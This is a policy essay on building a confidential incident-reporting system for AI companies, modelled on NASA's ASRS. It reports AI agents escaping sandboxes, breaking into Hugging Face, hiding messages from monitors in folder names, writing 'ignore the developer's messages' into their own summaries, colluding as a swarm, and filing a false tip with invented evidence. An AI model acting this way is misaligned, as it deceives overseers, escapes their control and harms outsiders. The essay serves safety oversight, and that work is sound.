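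A pilot in that position today fills in a form on paper or online. In NASA's *Electronic Report Submission (ERS)*, staff advise reporters not to save the finished report on a shared computer, such as one at work. The top of the form is an identification strip for the reporter's contact details. It carries the promise "NO RECORD WILL BE KEPT OF YOUR IDENTITY", in a version that NASA (2021) reproduced. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular that governs the scheme, give the steps that follow:

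1. NASA stamps the report with the date and time of receipt, and two analysts read it within five working days. They send accounts of accidents to the crash investigators and the FAA, and accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still on them.
2. Analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which records need full analysis. Less than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.
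3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything the form left vague.
4. NASA posts the stamped strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff remove or generalise names, dates and times, as NASA's *UAS Safety* explains to drone operators. They also remove the names of companies.
5. After a final check, the record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original.

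If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends out a de-identified warning without waiting for the last step.

Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) must make any call to a reporter before they return the identification strip, because afterwards nobody at NASA knows who filed the report. Reports are therefore confidential at first and anonymous once the strip is returned. The FAA, which pays for the system, says that nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is not an independent source, but people would be unlikely to have filed 106,087 reports in 2023 if they had known of a leak. NASA also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline while they handle reports.

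Until 1995, staff deleted the make and model of the aircraft from reports, according to the FAA. The database now includes them, which carries little risk of identifying who reported because the industry has thousands of similar aircraft.

### What the waiver covers

ASRS reporters get two kinds of legal protection. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action, except where the report concerns an accident or a crime. But the FAA often learns of a mistake in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw the aircraft on radar, and it can then investigate as usual. At that point the pilot produces the strip. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if four conditions hold:

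- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The identification strip that NASA returns to a reporter protects only the person named on it, so a captain cannot file on behalf of the first officer. NASA also said that several reports of one event give a fuller picture, according to AINonline's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007). A reporting system for AI incidents could copy this rule. If on-call engineers each had to file to gain protection, they would provide several accounts of the same incident.

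The conditions would need more adjustment to suit an AI company. Nobody at OpenAI meant agents to reach the internet on 26 May, so that escape was inadvertent, but restarting the tests on 7 July was a choice. Inadvertent and deliberate acts are hard to tell apart even in pilots' cases. Rotor & Wing International calls the question "daunting" and notes that lawyers long relied on a 1982 court ruling to answer it.

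The 10-day limit would work well for AI because it runs from when the reporter should have known. One OpenAI team knew about the May escape around the time it happened, so the company could not have argued that the 10 days started when its leaders found out. The five-year rule would work badly, since a company that runs millions of agent tasks would lose its protection almost immediately. A better rule would withdraw protection when a failure recurs from a cause the company had already reported and said it had fixed.

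The larger difficulty is that AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, whereas Accascina's waiver protected the licence he needed to fly. They mostly fear their employers, and the FAA's waiver does not restrain employers. Secrecy would have to provide most of the engineers' protection, and laws against retaliation the rest.

### Confidential reports, anonymous reports and the mailbox

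Fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people don't report incidents, according to the studies that Wei and Heim reviewed. This fear persists even in anonymous systems, presumably because reporters know that the details they give may identify them. Fear can also affect which events people report, so a system that exposes its reporters may receive a biased sample of incidents as well as fewer reports.

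Wei and Heim suggest that anonymity suits people outside the chain of responsibility, such as members of the public, especially when the aim is accountability. For an employee who may have contributed to the failure, they think a confidential or open system can work with extra protection. They add that anonymous reports may be less reliable, and duplicates are hard to match, which makes rates harder to estimate.

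An anonymous mailbox lets the recipient of a report ask the reporter questions without knowing who the reporter is. Lowenstein Sandler (2019), a law firm, described one that the New York attorney general had opened for whistleblowers. Users had to install Tor, software that routes internet traffic through several relays so that the receiving site cannot see where it came from. After filing a complaint, each user received a unique code, which they could use to return and exchange private messages with the office about that complaint.

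A mailbox for AI incidents could work the same way. An analyst might ask which kind of server the agent used and whether the test had stopped, and the engineer could answer the next evening from her own computer. If the analyst doubted that she worked at the company, he could ask for a detail that only an insider would know. The code could also replace the ASRS strip. If her employer punished her months later, she could reveal the code to prove that she had reported on a certain date.

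The mailbox fails if the reporter never checks it again or loses the code. It also cannot hide what she writes, and a company may notice Tor running on a work laptop. Most reporters will probably accept a confidential channel once the body has a good record, as nearly all of the first ASRS reporters did. A new body has no record, so it should offer the mailbox from the start.

### When a date can name the company

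Suppose there are six frontier developers and only one of them released a shopping agent in March. If a public record reads "March, shopping agent, unauthorised purchase", rivals and journalists could identify the company by comparing the record with release dates, job advertisements and press reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on a related problem, in which attackers recovered sensitive information about users from data that companies had already pseudonymised or aggregated.

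These measures do not protect a reporter from her own manager, who already knows which company the report is about and wants to know who sent it. The reporting body can help by never disclosing whether a warning came from an employee, a company or an outside victim, and by deleting details that only one person could have seen.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes reports that avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to hold a sufficient number of reports. The amount of detail would depend on whether the report was for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce the failure or for a court. This is safer than NASA's approach, but it loses the reporters' narratives, which are the part of ASRS that the FAA recommends for understanding hazards and human error. No set of tick-boxes would have captured Accascina's garbled radio call.

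One compromise is for the body that collects reports to keep the narrative internal and write a separate version for each audience. The table shows these versions for the OpenAI alert of 27 June, as if an engineer had reported it in confidence.

| Detail | Original report | Warning to all developers, same day | Public record, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Removed | Removed |
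| Date | 27 June 2026 | Removed | 2026 |
| Equipment | Package server running Artifactory | Package server, with the software named | Shared internal server |
| Event | Agents probed the internal network from the server | Kept | Agents went beyond the systems set aside for them |
| Discovery | Responders traced an alert to an improvised message board | Kept | Automated alert |
| Response | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Removed | Kept |

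The two edited versions keep different details for different readers. An engineer at another developer needs the technical detail that night to check her own server, but she does not need the date. A reader a year later learns more from the decision to continue testing. OpenAI's managers would recognise the incident in either version, but they could not tell from the warning who had reported it.

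### Delay, thresholds, noise and escrow

Delaying publication makes it harder to connect a record with a product launch or a week of bad press. The body can publish stories and statistics in yearly batches with little loss. Urgent warnings cannot be delayed, as the June alert at OpenAI showed, so the body should leave out the date instead.

For statistics, the usual protection is a minimum cell size, which is a rule against publishing any count below a set number. Suppose the body receives 30 reports in a quarter: 12 about escapes, 15 about unauthorised messages or purchases, and 3 about hidden communication between agents. If the minimum is 5, the body leaves the last count blank. Anyone can recover it by subtracting 12 and 15 from 30, so the body must also hide the total or another category's count.

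Each published count should include a minimum number of reports and draw on at least three companies. Without the second rule, one company could have sent all the reports. If only two contributed, either could subtract its own reports and learn how many the other had sent. Under both rules, many quarterly cells would be empty, and the body would have to publish yearly figures instead.

Another option is to add random noise to each count. A standard recipe, known as differential privacy, uses the Laplace distribution, whose density is

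(1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b)

and whose standard deviation is √2 · b. With b = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4. Adding or removing any single report then changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so a reader can infer little about whether that report exists.

Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 barely affects a count of 300, where it amounts to less than half a percent, but it badly distorts small counts, including those of the rare events that matter most for safety. If the true count is 3, the published figure would be off by two or more about 14% of the time. A real doubling from 3 to 6 could easily be hidden, because the difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 2.

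Hiding a whole company is harder still. Suppose n companies each send the same number of reports. To hide one company's entire contribution to the same standard, b must equal that company's count, so the noise has a standard deviation of √2/n times the total. That is 1.4% of the total with a hundred companies and 24% with six, however many reports arrive. Among frontier developers, noise can therefore hide a single report, but enough noise to hide a whole developer would make most statistics useless. The body also has to draw the noise once for each figure and reuse it whenever it republishes that figure. If it published the same count four times with fresh noise, a reader could average the four and halve the error.

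An escrow system protects reporters by keeping each report sealed until a second one matches it on a few fields, such as the company, the type of event and the month. An engineer who deposits a report therefore knows that she will not be the only accuser or witness when it is opened. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had used an escrow, the system would have opened both reports when it received the second.

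With six companies and 12 event types, matching reports by company, event type and month gives only 864 possible combinations a year. If the body stored these combinations scrambled with a public method, anybody who obtained the list could scramble all 864 and identify every entry in under a second. The scrambling should therefore depend on a secret key held by a separate trustee. The body should also not tell depositors about a match until it has checked both reports, or a manager could file a false report to find out whether a real one exists.

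Escrow works poorly for a hazard that only one person has noticed, because the report may stay sealed forever. It is better suited to accusations and recurring worries. The form could ask the engineer whether the danger is immediate and send her to the mailbox instead if she says yes.

### Lawsuits, records requests and trade secrets

In an American lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. The FAA's circular limits what the FAA and NASA may do with a report, but it does not protect pilots from private litigants. The main obstacle to a passenger's lawyer obtaining a pilot's name is that NASA has already mailed the identification strip back to the pilot and destroyed the original report.

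An AI reporting body could follow the same practice on a fixed timetable. Destroying records after a subpoena has arrived could be an offence, so the timetable must not depend on who requests them. The body would also need to destroy records quickly, because a lawsuit over an AI incident may be filed within weeks.

A company that has had an incident may have to preserve documents as soon as it reasonably expects an investigation, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* warns. Legislators who want to shield reports from discovery should protect the report and the reporter's conversations with analysts, but not the server logs. Otherwise a company could shield embarrassing evidence by attaching it to a report.

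Without protection, companies tend to be less open, even internally. In a paper arguing for confidential reporting, NASA observed that fear of liability can distort an airline's internal investigations despite limited immunity. Staff may not be fully open about their mistakes, and the airline may be tempted to suppress whatever makes it look bad.

A public agency also has to answer freedom-of-information requests. NASA can safely supply ASRS records free on request because it has already de-identified them. An AI reporting body could have to release original reports during the days or weeks it still held them, so its founding law should exempt them from these requests, as California's law does for reports to its emergency office.

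Trade secrets are easier to protect than companies sometimes suggest. Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", in which each recipient gets only the information it needs. An incident report would describe the hazardous behaviour and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Other developers and outside experts would not see the company's name, but the government probably would, since it may need to act. This works for most incidents, but not when the training method is the cause, as it might be if a reward for finishing tasks had taught a model to escape.

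An employee also risks disclosing her employer's trade secrets in her report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity if she discloses them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not cover a report to a non-profit host, and a problem such as a badly configured test environment may not violate any law. Unless Congress widened the immunity, a voluntary channel would have to ask reporters to leave out trade secrets, and its analysts would have to avoid asking for them.

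### Protection for AI company staff

Existing protections for AI workers mostly cover people who make accusations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to have whistleblower protections. The statute's specific safeguards cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who finds AI agents' notes on a package server may fall outside that group. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that an early draft of New York's RAISE Act also protected employees, but lawmakers have since rewritten the act, so workers should check the final text before relying on those protections.

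On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers and others with inside knowledge to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. They can report anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her office can sue under the state's data security law and the federal law against hacking, and from January 2027 under the RAISE Act. In November she created a unit to lead that enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

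The portal suits a report such as "executives told us to keep quiet", because the office that reads it can act on it. It is a poor place to report "I misconfigured the sandbox and an agent got out", since the writer would be giving a prosecutor evidence against her employer and perhaps herself. Pilots refused that kind of arrangement in 1975. A learning channel should link to the portal, explain in a sentence how the two differ, and let the reporter choose.

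The portal may still lead companies to improve their internal reporting, even if only out of fear of legal trouble. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advise AI firms to check that employees have a meaningful way to raise concerns internally before they go outside, and to train managers not to retaliate. They warn that any action against a worker who has complained, or may be about to, now carries "significant legal risk".

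### Safe harbours and the people harmed

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that a company that shares an incident gets bad publicity while everyone else benefits. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes that India combine a safe harbour for good-faith reports with access to anonymised findings from the whole industry, so that reporters also benefit.

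The law can require reporting and still protect those who report. European aviation law has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires reports to be de-identified, and follows a "just culture" principle. This principle protects people who make honest mistakes, but not those who commit gross negligence or deliberate violations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends a similar approach for the reports that Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires from providers.

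Protection for those who report has to be predictable. American aviation companies can disclose their own violations to the FAA, but the agency does not have to protect them in return. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can question a company's qualifications and shut it down. The airlines' Aviation Safety Action Program is more predictable. A committee of the FAA, the employer and the union reviews each report, and the FAA generally takes no action if all three agree to accept it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. AI staff have no union to represent them on such a committee, so they would need to elect someone.

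The FAA could also make its promise largely on its own, because it controlled the penalties that pilots feared. No single authority has that control over AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general sued, the European Commission could use its new power to fine, and federal prosecutors could in principle have considered the hacking. A waiver from one of them would not bind the others. A central body should therefore never promise immunity itself, and a useful American safe harbour would probably need an act of Congress that also binds the states.

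Congress may not want to pass an immunity law. Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, thought immunity would be "a hard sell" after so many companies had disclosed containment failures. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists, but that does not really address Flores's objection.

People harmed by an incident have the best reason to object. Somebody whose private files an agent has copied needs to know that it happened, whose agent it was and what the company knew beforehand. If those facts are kept in a confidential database, the victim may never learn that there is anyone to sue. The moderator who was deleting pages from the German wiki needed to know whose agents were involved, which a de-identified lesson a year later would not have told him.

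Victims lose nothing from a safe harbour if nobody would have reported the event without it. Defenders of safe harbours usually make this argument, but it does not apply to every event. Hugging Face found the intruders itself, and a secrecy rule that stopped OpenAI from identifying its agents would have left Hugging Face worse off.

The FAA's waiver covers fines and suspensions, which are penalties imposed by the state, but it excludes accidents and does not cancel anyone's claim for damages. An AI safe harbour could similarly protect reports of hazards, near misses and escapes that harmed nobody outside the company. Where an outsider was harmed, the company could still avoid some fines if it told the victim the same day whose agent was responsible and what the agent had touched.

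The one real loss is that a shield against discovery would keep a victim's lawyer from seeing what might be the most useful document in the case, a candid report in which an engineer admits that the team had seen the problem before. The lawyer could still demand the logs and question the engineer under oath, but that would be slower and might produce less. Legislators could let a judge open a report when there is no other way to get the facts, but each exception would make engineers more careful about what they write.

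## Receiving, checking and investigating reports

An anonymous message that reads "one of our agents got out of its sandbox last week" can be nearly useless even if it is true. The analyst cannot tell which other developers to warn, whether the agent is still active, or how many similar runs ended without trouble, and she may have no way to write back and ask. The form therefore has to collect as much information as possible the first time.

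### What a usable report contains

Sidhu and colleagues compared the report forms of the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, and found that they collect different information. The Commission asks for a product's database number, serial or batch number and software version. CSET asks for technical documents such as model cards, and the OECD asks how much autonomy the system had and whether several systems interacted.

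Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with two features worth copying. First, reporters can submit a rough account early and complete it later. They mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and later reports quote the number that the receiving body gave the first one. Second, the template has separate fields for what the system did and what may have caused it.

The template also suits a product that has harmed a customer better than an agent that has left its test environment. The starred fields, presumably the compulsory ones, include the reporter's name, which rules out anonymous reports, and the type of harm, which is a poor fit for near misses. The list of intended uses includes facial recognition and hiring but not coding or hacking agents. Even the model's name can be uninformative. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the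 break-in was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so an outsider would not have recognized its name.

The fields below keep only the useful parts. The last two columns are judgements about what each kind of reporter is likely to know.

| Field | What to enter | Anonymous employee | Affected outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, first sign, end and notification, each marked known, estimated or unknown | Usually the first sign; a month is enough | When the effects began |
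| Model and setting | Model or a description of it; training, test, internal use or public product | Yes, though a code name may reveal her team | Rarely |
| Instructions | The task, and the limits the operator set | In outline | No |
| Actions | What the agent did, without a theory of why | Yes | Whatever reached its own systems |
| Safeguards | Controls that worked, failed or were switched off | Those she works with | Its own |
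| Exposure | Number of similar runs, and how many went wrong | A rough guess at best | No |
| Evidence | Which logs and transcripts exist, and how long the company will keep them | Yes, by description | Its own logs |

Reporters will leave the exposure field blank more often than any other. One of the cases OpenAI published in September 2026 involved an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself, including directions to ignore the developer's messages, into the summaries it used to carry on with long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, which would make the fault common if it had checked a thousand and very rare if it had checked ten million. The form should accept a rough answer, because an employee who can't give a figure can usually say whether there were hundreds of runs or millions.

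The evidence field should ask only for a description of the evidence. An engineer who copies server logs to her own computer may break her contract and give her employer a reason to dismiss her. If she instead reports that the logs exist and that the company deletes them after 30 days, the central body can preserve the evidence without identifying anyone by asking every developer to keep logs of that kind.

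### Occurrence, detection and notification

An incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when the developer noticed, and when the developer told somebody else. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false homicide tip, and the Philadelphia police heard about the incident at most a couple of weeks after that.

Operators who take a long time to detect incidents need better monitoring. If the delay comes between detection and notification, the remedy is a deadline or a legal department more willing to report. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that operators set a target for their average time to detection, which nobody can check unless the form asks both when the event began and when somebody noticed it.

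The date of detection is hard to establish. For the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could reasonably give 19 July, when an alert fired for "unusual identity-related API call activity", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), or 20 July, when staff identified the agents as their own. For the escapes that led to the break-in, the accurate date is late May, when one team already knew about them. The form should therefore ask for the date of the first sign of trouble and, separately, the date somebody understood it.

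End dates cause similar trouble. The Commission's template asks for one without defining it, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so a company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template defines the end as the return to normal functioning. By that definition, the German wiki incident would have ended when the agents stopped writing, although their messages were still online when researchers found them in late August. When an incident involves an outsider's systems, the form also needs the date those systems were clean.

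### Who notices

Automated monitors run continuously and aren't deterred by fear of retaliation. They raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July at OpenAI. But a monitor catches only what its designers thought of, so one that searched for notes in files would have missed agents hiding messages in folder names. The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 recommends "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its boundary. Under the guidance, operators should also assume that an agent's output may contain attacks on the monitor reading it, according to the National Law Review.

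Employees can report things that logs don't record, such as why a colleague thought it was safe to continue, but they need a channel for doing so. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only four clearly describe a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The others may have channels that they don't publicise.

People who might report also need to believe that speaking is safe, and events at OpenAI have made that harder. At the start of October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three blamed their dismissal on their outspokenness or their work with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company had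 told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals may discourage other staff from writing to a central body even if OpenAI's account is true, because those staff only have to think that the researchers might be telling the truth. The three warned of a chilling effect in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

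Outsiders whose systems an agent has touched risk the least by reporting and often notice first, as Hugging Face did. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* lists an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, among the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties had made them public. Outsiders rarely know whose agent was involved, so they need a form that accepts "unknown" as the developer. They also need someone to read their reports. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their messages.

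A fourth, new source of reports is AI agents. In September 2026, two hotlines opened for agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). The idea is appealing because other agents were the only witnesses to much of what happened on OpenAI's package server.

The Hugging Face case gives little reason to expect much from reports by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings of outside researchers who examined the case. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together, and some wrote of sacrificing themselves for the swarm. One agent reasoned "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then went along with an experiment that would make its own task fail. Even this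 agent seems to have taken its doubts to its peers. According to OpenAI's timeline, monitoring alerts and a failed server raised the alarm.

Hotline operators also have to deal with AI agents that report things that never happened. In the Philadelphia tip, an AI model filed an anonymous report with invented evidence on a line meant for human witnesses. An attacker could cause such reports on purpose by planting instructions on a web page for agents to read. Agent reports are probably most useful for directing analysts to a particular log, where they can confirm or dismiss the report in minutes. Reports from a thousand copies of one model that have read the same log should count as one report.

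### Weighing one anonymous report

Analysts can roughly estimate how likely a report is to be true. To take an example with invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular developer had an agent escape last month and did not disclose it. If that happened, there is a 40% chance that somebody reports it, and if it did not, there is a 2% chance that somebody reports an escape anyway, out of malice or because they misread a test.

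Of 1,000 developers in that position, 50 would have had an escape, and 40% of those, or 20, would produce a report. Of the 950 that had no escape, 2%, or 19, would also produce one. Only 20 of the 39 reports would be real, so an analyst who receives one anonymous report should put the chance that the escape happened at 20/39, or about 51%, up from 5% before the report.

Suppose a second report arrives from someone else. Of the 20 real cases, 40% produce another report, leaving 8. Of the 19 false ones, 2% do, leaving 0.38. The chance that the case is real is now 8/8.38, or about 95%.

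If the same person wrote both reports, the chance that the story is true stays at 51%, because someone mistaken or malicious is about as likely to write again as someone telling the truth. Anonymity often prevents the analyst from knowing whether the reports came from the same person. Suppose any first reporter has a 10% chance of writing again under a new code, whether or not the story is true. A second report of unknown authorship then comes in 46% of the real cases and about 12% of the false ones, and raises the chance that the story is true to about 80%.

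Reports from different people are not necessarily independent. Two engineers may have heard the same rumour, and several people may report what they have just read in a newspaper story or an alert from the central body. The form should include a question about whether the reporter saw the event, saw records of it or heard about it from somebody else.

A correct answer to a good follow-up question can raise confidence in a report nearly as much as a second witness. Suppose the analyst uses the mailbox to ask for a detail she can check, and that a genuine reporter would get it right 80% of the time and a mistaken or malicious one 10% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability that the report is genuine from 51% to about 89%. Being able to ask such questions is the main practical argument for the mailbox over a form that gives the analyst no way to reply.

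The 2% figure matters most. If false reports were five times as common, at 10%, one report would raise the chance only to about 17%. Publicity or mass automated submissions could cause that increase in false reports without any change in honest reporting. At first these percentages will be guesses. The central body can improve them by having analysts write down a probability for each report before checking it, then comparing those probabilities with what turned out to be true.

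A 51% chance that a report is true is enough to justify asking a question, and perhaps issuing a de-identified warning if the weakness could exist elsewhere and is easy to check for. It is far too low to justify telling a regulator that a named company has hidden an escape.

### OpenAI's three tracks

Triage means deciding which reports to deal with first and how much work each deserves. The most detailed public example from an AI company is the scheme OpenAI set out on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case where a model acted against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish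 it.

OpenAI puts each case on one of three tracks. It aims to publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally complex cases that involve third parties, have no fixed timetable. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and security or legal obligations can delay the details.

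These tracks sort cases by how easy they are to write up, and the most urgent cases are often the hardest. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track for larger investigations. The company's worst known incident would therefore have had no deadline, while the case of a model that uploaded a file about the size of lakes in order to cite it could have had a six-day deadline. There are good reasons to take longer to explain a complicated case, but not to delay warning people. A central body should set a separate, much shorter deadline for warnings.

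The time limits also don't help when nobody flags a case promptly. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework dated from October 2025, 11 months earlier.

The main objection is that OpenAI decides what the public hears. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, treats the dismissals as a sign that AI labs alone control what people learn about their incidents. Employees can ask for disclosure, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. However, two employees had already warned executives about monitoring before the break-in, and this did not help them.

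OpenAI's reply is partly fair. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard existed, so the company was acting voluntarily. OpenAI says it leans towards publishing when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and that it wants other developers, researchers and regulators to help write more objective criteria. It also admitted that its six reports did not cover every case it knew of or reflect how severe such cases can be. This is more than most companies have offered, but outsiders still cannot see which cases OpenAI flagged and then kept private.

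A small addition would deal with much of this. OpenAI could send a central body a list of every flagged case, with its track and, if OpenAI chose not to publish it, the reason. Each quarter, the body could pick a few of the unpublished cases and ask to see the files. OpenAI would still control its announcements.

### Tens of thousands of cases

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the two companies' models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The behaviour included bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes and setting up message boards. Her unnamed sources said the total number of incidents could grow well beyond that.

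The number includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the attempts are not known to have caused any harm. Mills also cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs where the task was impossible without escaping. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that rate, about 670,000 such runs would produce 10,000 attempts.

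ASRS takes in more than 100,000 reports a year, so the number of reports is manageable in itself. But an agent's log can take longer to examine than a pilot's report, which is a short account by a person who has already decided what mattered. The log can run to thousands of steps, and the crucial one may look like routine work. The Hugging Face inquiry took three specialists six days on OpenAI's premises. If a company had 30,000 cases and 1% of them needed that much effort (both numbers are invented), it would need about 24 people working full-time for a year.

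A central body can't investigate every case separately. Its analysts would have less to read if cases were grouped by cause and those stopped by a planned control were only counted in the monthly tally. Analysts should still read a random sample of the tallied cases, because the developer may have sorted some wrongly. If they checked 300 of 30,000 supposedly minor cases and found nothing serious, the 30,000 could still plausibly include as many as 300 serious ones. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting careless sorting but unreliable for finding rare disasters.

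Analysts should review reports in order of urgency, starting with those in which the agent may still be running or an outside victim may not know about the attack. Reports of escapes that ended months ago can be reviewed later, even if the escapes were dramatic.

### Investigating, and keeping the evidence

Few reports will get a full investigation, and those investigations will depend on what the company kept. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to save the model's weights, earlier versions saved during training, the test environment, and the sandbox and network logs. The National Law Review's summary also lists the actions and tool calls that the system rejected. These records help investigators distinguish an agent that was blocked 40 times before it got out from one that got out on its first attempt.

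Companies have reasons to delete such records, including privacy law and storage costs. The lawyers' summary advises companies to reconcile their deletion schedules with the guidance before an incident. Test environments need particular attention because engineers often rebuild them within hours to resume work, and an investigator who cannot rerun the test may never find out what triggered the agent's behavior.

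The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, the conditions, the safeguards in force and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. METR also wants them to find out whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. To find the cause, which may lie in how the company trained the model, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and study the training data. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, which strengthens the case for making such investigations routine.

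The investigators at OpenAI had much less than that. The company set the terms, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that it limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, an even shorter period than the one Casar described. OpenAI's own technical report covered the full two months in less depth. The company says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, which counts in the company's favour, but a limited scope can keep out more than redaction does.

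The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to search the logs. Reading them by hand in the time available was "completely infeasible", according to the report, quoted in Mother Jones. The results were unreliable. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous". The investigators noticed no lies from the model but were not confident that they would have caught one. Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the team, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he expects that to change.

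The October guidance recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the family under investigation cross-check the rest. Both steps are sensible, but two models from different companies may well wrongly accept the same plausible excuse. Investigators can test for this by planting a few invented episodes in a copy of the logs, some with a reassuring explanation attached, and counting how many the AI reader flags. If it misses half of them, its failure to find anything else is very weak evidence that nothing else happened.

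## Estimating how often incidents happen from incomplete reports

Searches of a company's logs miss some incidents, and reports from people also fall short, by an amount that changes from year to year. The number of reports a central body can expect depends on four quantities multiplied together:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × detection probability × reporting probability

Exposure here is the number of agent runs, the incident rate is the number of incidents per run, and detection probability is the share of incidents that anybody notices.

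The figures below are invented. They describe a developer whose agents behave no worse in the second year than in the first.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 runs | 4 | 4 |
| Incidents | 40 | 100 |
| Share detected | 100% | 100% |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 25% | 40% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |

Reports quadrupled because the developer ran its agents 2.5 times as often and its staff became 1.6 times as likely to report. Reports can also stay flat while incidents become more frequent. For example, the dismissal of some outspoken staff might cut the share of incidents reported from 25% to 12.5%. If the incident rate doubled in the same year, the same 100,000 runs would still produce 10 reports, and nobody outside the developer would see a change.

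To estimate the rate, an analyst divides the reports by the other three quantities, so 40 ÷ (250,000 × 1 × 0.40) gives 4 per 10,000. If she hadn't noticed that reporting had improved and still used 25%, she would get 6.4 per 10,000 and wrongly conclude that the rate had risen by 60%. She also can't tell from reports alone whether incidents are going unnoticed or unreported. A company that notices 80% of its incidents and reports 30% of those sends in as many reports as one with the same number of incidents that notices 30% and reports 80%, although the first needs staff who are more willing to report and the second needs better monitoring. The equation also assumes that analysts have already removed false reports and duplicates.

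### How much goes unreported elsewhere

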